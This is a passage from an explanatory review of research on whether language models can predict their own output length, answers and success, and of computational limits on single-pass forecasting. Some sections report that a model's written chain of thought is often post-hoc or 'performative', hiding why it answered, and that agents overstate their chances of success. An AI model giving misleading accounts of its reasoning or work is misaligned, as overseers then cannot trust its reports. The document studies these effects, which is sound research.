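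This is more than a correlation, but Merzouk and colleagues note several caveats. They selected the layer and the moderate range after seeing results for three layers. At layer 16, even the weakest push towards longer answers made 67% of them reach the length limit, and at layer 8 the same push made answers shorter. They did not steer along random directions for comparison, so other directions might change the length too. They also did not check whether the maths stayed correct. Finally, the experiment doesn't show that the model uses this direction without steering. To test that, researchers would have to remove the direction's natural activity during ordinary writing and see whether the length changes.

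### The entropy-guided predictor and the Length Value Model

Other teams tried to build the most accurate predictor they could, without limiting themselves to a linear probe. They use different measures of accuracy, so their headline figures aren't directly comparable.

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Output Length via Entropy-Guided Representations*, combine the hidden states of all the prompt's tokens in a weighted average. The weights depend on entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token:

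H = −Σ p · log p

Xie and colleagues use a small network to estimate the length of an answer from a weighted average over token positions. Each position's weight is proportional to e^H, where H is the entropy of the model's probabilities for the next token, so the positions where the model is least certain count most. On a benchmark of long texts, reasoning and samples from reinforcement learning, the average error was between 102 and 111 tokens for four models. They report an error 29% lower than that of the best earlier method.

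Two other teams have not reproduced this advantage. Wang and colleagues measured an average error of 113.2 tokens with the entropy-guided method on Qwen-2.5-7B, against 64.2 for a predictor that reads only the last token's hidden state. They found that the weights concentrated on a few early tokens, whose hidden states can't reflect the rest of the prompt. Shi and colleagues measured an error of 466.8 tokens with the method, against 181.2 with an unweighted average. Both teams wrote their own versions of the method, which may explain some of the difference, but the benefit of weighting by entropy now looks doubtful.

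Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Value Model*, train a separate language model to read the text and estimate how much remains at each token. Since lengths range from a few tokens to more than 32,000, the model predicts a transformed value between −1 and 0. With r tokens left, this value is

V = −(1 − γ^r)

where γ is a constant slightly below 1. Zhang and colleagues choose γ so that a length that only 1% of answers exceed has the value −0.99. If that length is 10,000 tokens, an answer with 1,000 tokens left has the value −0.37 and one with 5,000 left has −0.90. The scale therefore gives more room to differences between short remainders than between long ones.

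At the end of the prompt, the largest version, with 32 billion parameters, had an average error of 9.8% for maths, 14.9% for code and 17.1% for general instructions. The smallest, with 1.5 billion, had errors of 17.0%, 29.0% and 33.0%. These errors were measured against a typical length calculated from 64 sampled answers, which averages out most of the chance variation, so a perfect forecaster could score close to 0%. For a single answer to one of the chat prompts in the study by Shi and colleagues, even a perfect forecaster would typically be off by about 12% of the average length.

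Zhang and colleagues also compared both methods on 8,192 maths problems answered by Qwen2.5-7B. For forecasts made before the first token, the Length Value Model had an error of 26.9% and the entropy-guided predictor 32.6%. For forecasts updated during the answer, the errors were 15.1% and 26.7% respectively. The Length Value Model's 26.9% is far above the 17.0% that even its smallest version had on maths in the other test, so the error evidently depends a great deal on how the model is tested.

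The Length Value Model provides weaker evidence than a probe about what the answering model represents, because it is a full language model that Zhang and colleagues trained to predict length, and it can work out a likely length on its own. Its estimates of the remaining length respond to some of the same words as the linear probe's, increasing at "wait", "think" and "try" and decreasing at "therefore" and "clearly". As with the linear probe, these shifts may reflect what usually follows the words in the training data.

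Wen and colleagues forecast length using a network that some servers already run to draft the next few tokens for the main model to check. Because this network is trained to look ahead, they expected its internal states to contain more information about length. The error in their forecasts on a set of chat conversations fell from 80.6 to 67.6 tokens as the answer progressed, and the initial forecasts were more accurate than the lengths models stated when asked.

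### A model that settles its length before its words

All of these forecasts concern models that write from left to right. DiffusionGemma, a text-diffusion model from Google DeepMind, instead starts with a canvas of 256 random tokens and revises the whole canvas repeatedly, usually 12 to 16 times. Any positions after the end of the answer contain padding.

In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) asked the model to explain photosynthesis in two sentences. After the first revision, it gave padding a probability of nearly 100% at every position after the 55th, although many earlier words were still uncertain. The finished answer had 50 tokens.

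The padding probabilities also yield an estimate of the length. If qᵢ is the probability that position i contains padding, the expected length is

E[L] = Σ (1 − qᵢ)

A canvas of three positions with padding probabilities of 0, 0.2 and 0.9 has an expected length of 1 + 0.8 + 0.1 = 1.9 tokens. Engels and colleagues varied the number of sentences in the photosynthesis request and found that the estimate closely followed the final length after one revision and was almost exact after three.

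A left-to-right model can write its first sentence without fixing where the last one ends. DiffusionGemma has to assign probabilities at every position from the start, so its first draft already includes a provisional ending, which later revisions can move. When answering a question about square numbers, it first gave similar probabilities to a one-digit and a two-digit answer, and the position of all the following words depended on the number of digits.

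The photosynthesis test is a small, easy case study. The prompt states the number of sentences, so a reader could also estimate the length from it, and Engels and colleagues don't compare the model with such a baseline. For an answer longer than 256 tokens, the model fills several canvases one after another, so the padding in the first canvas can't show the answer's total length.

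## Can a model foresee the conclusion it will reach after reasoning?

Many models now write a long chain of thought before they answer. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave Qwen3-32B tasks on which this reasoning averaged more than 7,000 tokens. The conclusion may be a single letter or number, so almost all the difficulty of forecasting it comes from the steps that lead to it. A forecast can skip those steps if the model has in effect chosen its answer by the time it finishes reading the question, but if the reasoning determines the answer, an accurate forecast needs a shorter way to reach the same result.

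### Forecasting a verdict on an ethical dilemma

Naphade and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash write 750 dilemmas with two options each. The dilemmas combine six moral conflicts, such as loyalty against truth, with different relationships, settings and complications. The researchers kept the 196 on which three judge models disagreed strongly. For each of these, they asked the model under test for the probability that it would take each option, in three ways:

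- p is the answer after step-by-step reasoning, averaged over 10 runs.
- p′ is the model's forecast of that answer, made without reasoning.
- p* is the model's immediate answer, also without reasoning.

They then measured how far p′ and p* were from p, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(p ‖ p′) = Σ pᵢ · ln(pᵢ / p′ᵢ)

The sum runs over the two options. The divergence is 0 when the two sets of probabilities match, and it grows quickly when the forecast assigns very little probability to an option that has substantial probability under p.

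Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives option A 80% after reasoning. It had forecast 70%, and its immediate answer was 40%.

KL(p ‖ p′) = 0.8 · ln(0.8/0.7) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.3) ≈ 0.03

KL(p ‖ p*) = 0.8 · ln(0.8/0.4) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.6) ≈ 0.33

Here the model's forecast is much closer to its conclusion after reasoning than its immediate answer is. Naphade and colleagues found the same pattern in OpenAI's GPT-5.2 when they varied the reasoning effort used to produce p from none to extra high. They conclude that models have access to their long-term behaviour without fully simulating it.

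A simpler explanation for the result is that the forecasting prompt may just make the model answer more cautiously, because it mentions a detailed reasoning process and includes an instruction to consider its own biases. In the invented example, an uninformed forecast of 50% has a divergence of 0.19, which is also lower than that of the immediate answer. A forecast of 99% for option A has a divergence of 0.43, although it favours the right option. A prompt that only makes the answers less extreme could therefore lower the average divergence. To rule this out, one could compare the forecasts with a constant 50% and with the answers to a prompt that asks for a balanced judgement but doesn't mention future reasoning.

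The paper gives two versions of the prompt for the immediate answer. One asks for the probabilities, while the other first tells the model to think the scenario through carefully. The second would partly control for caution, but it is unclear which version produced the GPT-5.2 result.

All three sets of probabilities are also the model's own statements. A model that writes "0.8" after reasoning might choose option A every time if it had to act. The experiment therefore tests whether a model can predict the number it will write, not whether it can predict how often it will choose each option.

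### Attention during the forecast

To find out why the forecast differs from the immediate answer, Naphade and colleagues took a different model, Qwen3-32B, and applied its final output step to the hidden state at each layer, which shows how strongly that state points to A or B. The forecast and the immediate answer diverged at layer 60 of 64. At that layer, the last token's attention was spread more widely over the prompt when the model was forecasting, and the share on the last token itself was 0.008, compared with 0.059 for the immediate answer.

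The researchers then gave the immediate-answer run the attention pattern from the forecasting run. This reproduced 23.9% of the shift between A and B, so most of it has some other cause. The forecasting prompt is also longer, so the model has more tokens to attend to.

Naphade and colleagues suggest that wider attention leads to a broader and more careful analysis of the dilemma. If so, this favours the simpler reading, because a model can answer more carefully without predicting its own reasoning. They also found that models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021), but that test pooled all the tasks in their benchmark. A model's careful answer is also likely to resemble its own reasoned answer more than another model's careful answer would.

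### Reading the answer before the reasoning starts

Probes avoid the effect of a special prompt because they read the hidden states that the ordinary question produces. Dong and colleagues had earlier used them to predict multiple-choice answers that followed a brief explanation. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) used probes to predict the answers that five models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, gave after reasoning about four kinds of yes-or-no question. They averaged the hidden states at the last token before the reasoning, separately for the questions that the model went on to answer "yes" and "no". The difference between the two averages defines a direction, and the probe scores a new question by how closely its hidden state aligns with that direction.

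The table gives results for two of the models. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The gain is the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the model reasons before answering.

| Question | Gain, Gemma 2 9B | AUC, Gemma 2 9B | Gain, Qwen 2.5 7B | AUC, Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
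| Does this statement contain an anachronism? | +0.4 | 0.999 | +11.8 | 1.000 |
| Is this behaviour acceptable? | −1.2 | 0.996 | −0.6 | 0.998 |
| Is this sentence about sport plausible? | +11.2 | 0.956 | +7.4 | 0.961 |
| Does this conclusion follow logically? | +24.2 | 0.878 | +10.2 | 0.778 |

These probes probably do more than detect the correct answer. Gemma was wrong on about 12% of the anachronism questions, and a probe that detected only the correct answer would have mispredicted Gemma's answers to those questions.

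Cox and colleagues conclude that answers are harder to predict before reasoning on tasks where reasoning helps more. This holds on average but not for every model. Reasoning improved Qwen's accuracy about as much on anachronisms as on logic, yet its answers were perfectly predictable on anachronisms and much less predictable on logic. On anachronisms, the model's state at the end of the prompt may already have reflected how reasoning would help.

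### Reasoning that follows a choice and reasoning that changes it

Even when an answer can be predicted before the reasoning, the reasoning may still be able to change it. Cox and colleagues took answers the models had got right and replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, at most 20% of the answers changed, so most of these answers did not depend on the written reasoning. But when they replaced the reasoning with a version containing a mistake, more than half of the answers on the anachronism task changed in every model, although these were among the most predictable answers in the study. A forecast can therefore be almost perfect even when the reasoning could change the answer, as long as the reasoning normally agrees with the initial choice.

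The researchers also pushed the hidden states along the probe's direction while the model was writing. This flipped answers more often than pushes of the same size in unrelated directions, and the reasoning often changed to fit the new answer. One model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and then gave the answer that this false premise supported. In other cases, the model wrote true statements and then gave an answer that contradicted them. In both cases, a reader couldn't tell from the text why the model answered as it did. Because the push continued throughout the reasoning and the answer, this experiment doesn't show that the state before the reasoning determines the answer by itself.

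In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the answers of two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, during the models' reasoning. Their probe takes a weighted average of the hidden states of all tokens so far and predicts which of four options the model will choose. They compared the probe with another language model that read only the written reasoning and reported any answer the text indicated.

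On MMLU, a set of exam questions that mostly require recall, the probe was accurate from the start of the reasoning, long before the answer appeared in the text. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses, its confidence in one option stayed at or above 90% from beginning to end. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probe started near chance and improved gradually, at about the same rate as the model that read the text. The difference between easy and hard questions was smaller in GPT-OSS.

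Even on MMLU, the probe could be confident early and wrong. On a question about Python 3, its confidence in an answer based on Python 2 had risen to 90% by step 38, when DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning identified the difference between the versions. Both the reasoning and the probe's prediction then switched to a different answer. Reconsideration, backtracking and sudden realisations were less than half as common in the responses where the probe was confident throughout (0.020 per step against 0.045). They therefore seem to reflect real uncertainty, although Boppana and colleagues found no consistent link between their timing and shifts in the probe's prediction.

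### When the answer depends on every step

Xu and colleagues included tasks that can't be solved by recall. In the parity task, the model counts how often a digit occurs in a sequence and says whether the total is even or odd. They probed a 7-billion-parameter model, trained for these tasks, after it had counted each of the last four digits. The probe assigned the correct final answer probabilities of 0.49, 0.51, 0.51 and 0.97, where guessing gives 0.50. One digit before the end, the probe was still near chance, even though the remaining digit was in the prompt. The results for Qwen3-32B were similar.

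Questions about common sense and general knowledge produced an early signal of the answer, as in the work of Boppana and colleagues. But the option it indicated was correct less often than the one the model chose when it answered without reasoning. Xu and colleagues therefore describe the signal as a rough impression of the answer, not the result of a plan.

A rough forecast can still show when reasoning is unnecessary. Xu and colleagues had Qwen3-32B skip the reasoning and answer whenever the probe was confident within the first five tokens. It did so for 16.2% of the common-sense questions, 1.2% of GPQA questions and none of the parity problems, and its accuracy fell by only 0.03 percentage points on average.

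Most hidden states within a chain of thought don't carry a usable answer either. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) copied such states into runs where the same model answered directly. On average, 17% of the states recovered the answer in Llama 3.1 8B and 28% in Qwen 2.5 7B.

### The next word or the final answer?

A probe on hidden states during the reasoning can also seem to detect a decision when it only detects the next word. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this with puzzles in which the model names several candidates before choosing one. They trained one probe to predict the next candidate the model would mention and another to predict its final answer, and applied both just before the model named a wrong candidate.

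For Qwen3.5-4B, the first probe was right 96.6% of the time and the second 22.1%, barely above chance (18.6%). The final answer became readable only shortly before the model wrote it in its conclusion, with accuracy rising from 18.2% sixteen tokens before to 85.7% one token before.

The pattern reversed when Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU. The probe predicted the final answer much more accurately than the next option, and could do so even before any option letter had appeared. On the 102 questions that Qwen3-8B got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one only 11.5%, so it was tracking the model's choice rather than the correct answer. Han and colleagues can't say what caused the reversal, because the model, the task, the probe and the positions all changed. Their results don't refute the early signals on exam questions, but they show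 that when a probe scores well during the reasoning, researchers need to check whether it is only predicting the next word.

How early a model's answer can be predicted also depends on the model's size. Boppana and colleagues found that answers became readable much later in smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1 than in the full model. Han and colleagues got only 29.4% accuracy a quarter of the way through the reasoning of a 7-billion-parameter version, compared with 26.7% for always guessing the most common letter. A larger model can recall more answers directly, so it may not need reasoning for a question that a smaller model has to work out.

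### Will the answer be right?

As Binder and colleagues pointed out, whether an answer is correct depends on the truth as well as on the model. If a(x) is the set of correct answers to question x, the probability of a correct answer is

P(correct | x) = Σ p(y | x), summed over all y in a(x)

Suppose a model names Canberra as Australia's capital 70% of the time and Sydney 30% of the time. Its chance of being right is 70%, but would be 30% if the capital were Sydney. Its answer frequencies are the same in both cases, so it needs other evidence to forecast its success, such as how familiar the subject is or how difficult the question looks.

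Kadavath and colleagues introduced this kind of forecast in 2022 as P(IK), the probability that "I know", and showed that language models can predict which questions they will answer correctly. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested a similar idea on six open models. They trained a probe on the hidden state at the end of each trivia question, then applied it to other subjects. They compared the probe with the model's stated confidence and with a classifier that used only the question text. The table shows the AUC for the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B.

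| Questions | Text only | Stated confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Countries of cities | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Olympic medals | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

For the other five models, the text classifier beat the probe on trivia, which both had been trained on. The probe beat the classifier when the subject changed, which suggests that it measures something more general than which topics a model is good at. Probe scores were also especially low for questions that a model answered with "I don't know".

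Success in maths can be predicted to some extent, despite the failure on school maths. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes directly on maths problems and got AUCs between 0.64 and 0.85. But the probes' forecasts became less accurate when the model reasoned for longer. As GPT-OSS-20B went from low to high reasoning effort, its success rate rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the linear probe's AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A nonlinear probe recovered most of the loss in AUC, reaching 0.76, but not when the task was to rank problems by success rate.

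Longer reasoning may make the outcome depend more on steps that haven't happened yet. However, the AUC of a classifier based only on the words of the problem also fell, from 0.68 to 0.58. The few problems that a model still fails after long reasoning may be harder to tell apart from the rest.

*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.88 for predicting whether a model with 4 billion parameters will write correct code, based on 444 programming tasks. Prompt length alone gave 0.66, but this baseline is too weak to show how much the hidden state adds. On tasks from the same benchmark, Lugoloobi and colleagues got 0.91 from the hidden states of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and 0.86 from the words of the prompt. For a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, predictions from the words of the prompt were slightly better than those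 from the linear probe (0.83 against 0.81).

### Forecasting success on longer tasks

When models state their chance of success in words, they usually overestimate it. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found this in every model they tested on 1,140 short Python tasks, although most of the models could tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance.

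In another experiment, they offered models nine coding contracts, one after another, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. The models had a 50% chance of being able to do each one. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures to accept only about half of the contracts, which raised its profits, but it became no better at recognising which tasks it could do. It had become more cautious in general, as GPT-5.2 may have when given the forecasting prompt in the dilemma experiment.

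Longer tasks add a second source of uncertainty, because success depends on what the model finds in the files and on the results of its actions. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 software tasks that require changes to several files. Before any attempt, a second copy of the model estimated the chance of success. It could read the files but not run or change anything. Another copy made an estimate after seeing the finished work.

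| Model | Actual success rate | Mean estimate after the work | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

The estimates made before the work were slightly better at separating successes from failures, even though they used less information. With only 100 tasks, none of these differences is statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that seeing a plausible-looking solution makes the model more confident. In one case, the model's advance estimate was 45% because it might not find an exact setting name. The estimate rose to 82% after the model saw the code, but the code failed.

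Getting more information during a task didn't reliably improve the forecasts either. Claude's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, but it fell by similar amounts on successful and failed tasks. In the study by Barkan and colleagues, models updated their estimates after every action, and only four of ten were significantly better at telling success from failure at the end than after the first step. Models that reasoned before each estimate did no better than those that didn't.

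These AUCs may even overstate how much the models foresee. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) points out that a single score over many tasks and steps reflects task difficulty and the number of steps already taken, as well as foresight. A model that gives low estimates of success for every hard task will score above chance, even if it can't predict which of its attempts at the same task will fail.

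## What does computational irreducibility mean for a text generator?

A process is computationally irreducible if there is no shortcut to its later states. The idea comes from the physicist Stephen Wolfram, who conjectured that most systems one can simulate step by step are irreducible, as Zwirn and Delahaye recount in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011). He studied irreducibility in cellular automata, which are simple enough to show exactly what a shortcut is.

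### Two cellular automata

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1. At every step, each cell's new value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns a new value to each pattern, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. A rule's number is its eight new values read as a binary number.

| Left neighbour, cell, right neighbour | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
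|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New value under Rule 90 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| New value under Rule 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Rule 90 sets a cell to 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. This is the same as adding the neighbours and keeping only whether the sum is odd (1) or even (0). Each number in Pascal's triangle is also the sum of the two neighbouring numbers above it. So if Rule 90 starts from a single 1, its n-th row is the n-th row of Pascal's triangle with each odd number replaced by 1, each even number replaced by 0, and an extra 0 between neighbouring entries. For example, row 5 of the triangle is 1, 5, 10, 10, 5, 1, which becomes 1 1 0 0 1 1 before adding the extra 0s.

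This gives a shortcut. Entry k of row n, counting from 0, is odd exactly when every binary digit that is 1 in k is also 1 in n. For n = 5, which is 101 in binary, entry 4 (100) is odd and entry 2 (010) is even. For row 1,000,000, the test compares 20 pairs of digits, which a computer can do all at once, whereas simulating the automaton takes a million steps, one after another. A similar shortcut works for any starting row, because each later cell depends only on whether the sum of certain starting cells is odd, and the digit test identifies those cells.

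Rule 110 differs from Rule 90 in only three of the eight patterns, but nobody has found such a formula for it. Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110 can carry out any computation, given a suitable starting row. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods later proved that predicting it is P-complete. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps no greater than some fixed power of the input length n, such as n² or n³. A problem in P is P-complete if every other problem in P can be converted into it with little computation, so a large parallel speed-up for Rule 110 would give one for every problem in P. Most complexity theorists think this is impossible, but nobody has proved it.

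Small speed-ups are always available. A table can list, for each of the 4,096 patterns of 12 cells, what the middle four cells will be four steps later, so one lookup replaces four steps. A larger table would replace more. "No shortcut" can therefore only mean that no method has an advantage that keeps growing with n.

### Zwirn and Delahaye's definition

Wolfram's idea of irreducibility is hard to state precisely. If it meant that every method has to pass through exactly the same states as the system, no system would qualify, because a program could compute a slightly altered version of each state and correct only the last one. If it meant only that no method is faster, it would include processes that an unrelated method can compute in the same time. Zwirn and Delahaye wanted a definition that covers both a method's speed and the states it passes through.

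Computational irreducibility can be defined using Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on a tape. Let Eₙ be the state of a process after n steps, and let T(n) be the time taken by the fastest machine that finds Eₙ by writing out E₁, E₂ and so on in order. For Rule 110, this time grows as n², since there are n rows and each is up to two cells longer than the last.

Another machine approximates this procedure if it writes intermediate results r₁, r₂, …, rₙ in order, and a fixed helper program can turn each rᵢ into Eᵢ in F(i) steps, where

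F(n) / (T(n)/n) → 0 as n grows.

The conversion has to take much less time than an average step of the process, which takes T(n)/n. Zwirn and Delahaye call a process computationally irreducible if every machine that correctly computes Eₙ for all n approximates the step-by-step procedure in this sense. They prove that no machine can then compute Eₙ faster than T(n) by more than a constant factor. Rule 90 is not irreducible, because its shortcut computes row n without computing anything resembling the earlier rows.

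The bound on F is too strict. For Rule 110, T(n)/n grows in proportion to n, but so does the time needed to write down a row of 2n + 1 cells, so no helper program could be fast enough. Zwirn (2013), in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*, relaxed the bound to let a conversion take about as long as an average step. He also distinguished processes that have no shortcut for any n from those that have none for infinitely many n.

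Nobody had proved that any particular process meets either definition when these papers appeared. Zwirn and Delahaye list Rule 110, Rule 30 and the n-th prime number as candidates. An irregular appearance doesn't prove irreducibility, because a process can look irreducible in one notation and have a shortcut in another. Zwirn cites researchers who rewrote a game with simple rules as an equivalent process that seemed irreducible.

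| | Computational irreducibility | P-completeness |
|---|---|---|
| What grows | The number of steps, from a fixed start | The whole input, including the starting row |
| What it excludes | Any much faster method, and any different route | A large parallel speed-up, unless every problem in P has one |
| Status for Rule 110 | Conjectured | Proved |

Zenil, Soler-Toscano and Joosten (2011) emphasise in *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* that complexity classes describe how difficulty increases with the length of the input, so, unlike Wolfram's question, they don't apply to a machine with one fixed input.

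For language models, the difference between total work and serial steps matters more. One of Zwirn's candidates counts how many of the first n words in a list belong to some set. There seems to be no way to find the total without checking every word, so the function may well be irreducible. But the checks don't depend on each other, so n computers could do them at the same time and then add up the results. A forward pass also does a lot of work in parallel but takes few serial steps, so P-completeness is a better guide than irreducibility to what one pass can't forecast.

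### What one pass can compute

Qwen3-32B has 64 layers, so a forecast from a single pass can use at most 64 layers in series, while generating a 1,000-token answer uses 64,000. A longer prompt gives each layer more to do in parallel but doesn't add layers. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) measures this kind of limit by circuit depth. A circuit is a network of simple logic gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output.

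The class TC0 contains the problems that can be solved by circuits whose depth stays constant as the input gets longer, and whose number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. The gates compute AND, OR, NOT and majority, and can take any number of inputs. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. The smaller class AC0 is defined the same way, but without majority gates.

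Constant-depth circuits can determine whether a text of any length contains an odd number of sevens. Majority gates, with some of their inputs fixed, can test for every k at once whether there are at least k sevens. A few more layers turn these results into an exact count and check whether it is odd. Xu and colleagues' parity task is therefore solvable in a single pass in principle, although their probe stayed near chance until the model had counted the last digit. Predicting Rule 90 is also in TC0, because it combines the digit test with a check for an odd sum.

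The table shows how a transformer's abilities grow with the number of tokens it writes before its final answer, given a prompt of n tokens. It combines theoretical results from *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) and a survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026).

| Tokens written before the answer | Problems the model can solve |
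|---|---|
| None | At most those in TC0 |
| About log n | Still at most those in TC0 |
| About n | All that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can solve by reading the input once, and some others |
| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly those in P |

All four results assume that the model has a fixed number of layers and stores each number in about log n bits, which is 20 bits for a million tokens. Li, Liu and colleagues showed in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) that with a constant number of bits, a single pass can only solve problems in AC0. These upper limits hold for any parameter values that training could produce.

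The positive results are weaker, because they show only that suitable parameters exist. Merrill and Sabharwal also assume an idealised form of attention that averages equally over the tokens it selects, and a slightly generalised form of the normalisation inside each layer. They prove the result for P by making a transformer simulate a Turing machine, with one token for each step. Each token records the machine's state, the symbol it writes and the direction it moves along the tape. To find the symbol at the machine's current position, the transformer adds up the earlier moves, finds the last time the machine was at that position, and reads the symbol the machine wrote there.

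Li and colleagues similarly conclude that a model that writes T tokens can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can solve. In their experiments, chain of thought greatly improved accuracy on tasks that are hard to do in parallel, such as repeated squaring and working out a circuit's output, especially in models with few layers.

### Why some last tokens are hard to forecast

These results lead to an argument that no single pass can forecast every answer.

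1. Take a model that receives a starting row and a number of steps, correctly writes out the rows of Rule 110, and ends with the value of the middle cell. Merrill and Sabharwal's result guarantees that an idealised transformer can do this.
2. Suppose that a single pass, by this model or another transformer, always forecasts that last token from the prompt.
3. A single pass can only solve problems in TC0, so predicting Rule 110 would be in TC0.
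4. One can convert every problem in P into a question about Rule 110. If the conversions are also in TC0, then so is every problem in P, and TC0 = P.

The condition in step 4 holds for standard P-complete problems such as computing a circuit's output. If Rule 110 requires more complicated conversions that still use very little memory, the conclusion is instead that a computer can solve every problem in P with very little memory, which would be almost as surprising as TC0 = P.

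If TC0 and P are different, as most theorists expect, every single-pass forecaster must be wrong about infinitely many prompts, since a stored list of corrections could fix any finite number of errors. This limit applies to self-report forecasts made without chain of thought and to forecasts from small probes, which add only a few layers. A forecaster that writes out its reasoning can avoid the limit, but the table shows that about log n tokens are not enough.

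For very long answers, the conclusion holds even without assuming that TC0 and P differ. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a Turing machine can simulate a single pass over a prompt of n tokens in about n² steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, and that a transformer that writes n³ tokens can solve any problem a Turing machine can solve in n³ steps. By the time hierarchy theorem, which Zwirn and Delahaye also use, some of these problems can't be solved in about n² steps. Some idealised transformer therefore writes answers of about n³ tokens whose last token no single pass can always forecast. For a prompt of 100 tokens, the answer would be about a million tokens long. The argument fails when the answer is about as long as the prompt, because writing it can take about the same total work as a single pass. Writing the answer still takes many more serial steps, but showing that those steps are necessary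 requires separating TC0 from P.

### Has anyone separated TC0 from P?

Kolaitis and Sengupta listed the question as open in August 2026. Researchers had not even separated TC0 from NC1, a class between TC0 and P that allows depth to grow with log n. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) also describes that separation as a major open problem. Merrill and Sabharwal call some simple problems "provably unsolvable" in a single pass in their abstract, but these proofs also assume that the larger classes contain problems outside TC0.

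Two proofs from November 2026 are related but don't settle the matter. According to Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Anthropic proved that VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI published its own proof later the same day. The theorem shows that algebraic circuits, which add and multiply numbers, need more than polynomially many operations to compute the permanent of a matrix, which is the determinant without the minus signs. TC0 and P concern computations on bits, and Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) notes that nobody knows whether such computations can solve problems as hard as the permanent in polynomial time.

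The other result does concern circuits that work on bits. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, a paper by an OpenAI model contains a proof that checking a list of n items for duplicates takes at least n(log n)ᵃ gates, where a is a positive constant. Earlier bounds for comparable problems grew only in proportion to n. The new bound is on the number of gates, not the depth. A constant-depth circuit can compare every pair of items at once and check whether any pair matches, so this problem is in TC0 and can't separate TC0 from P.

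### Worst cases and real models

The argument so far proves only that some prompts are hard to forecast, so it doesn't rule out a forecaster that is wrong about just one prompt in a million. Its example is a prompt that makes the model run a demanding computation with a long chain of exact steps, and ordinary prose rarely depends on a chain like that.

The theorems also describe what happens as prompts grow without limit, but a real model accepts prompts only up to a maximum length, so a table could in principle store the model's greedy answer to every possible prompt. Zwirn and Delahaye similarly point out that the fastest program for any single result simply prints that result.

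Even without such a table, a single pass may be able to forecast short computations. If each of 64 layers advanced Rule 110 by four steps, as the lookup table for 12 cells does, one pass could cover 256 steps. The theorems don't give the length at which a particular model's forecasts start to fail, which depends on the model's size and what it has learned.

### Language models as universal computers

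Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, showed that Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001 can in principle run any program. They used a Lag system, a simple model of computation whose memory is a string of symbols. At each step, the system reads the first two symbols, adds one or two to the end according to a fixed rule, and deletes the first. A Lag system with 2,027 rules can simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program. With a suitable prompt and greedy decoding, Gemini applied every rule correctly.

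In *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) reduced the number of rules to 1,857 and got the same result with Meta's Llama 4. They also used untrained models with random parameters. For these, they trained separate networks to translate the Lag system's symbols into inputs that produced the right outputs, without changing the models.

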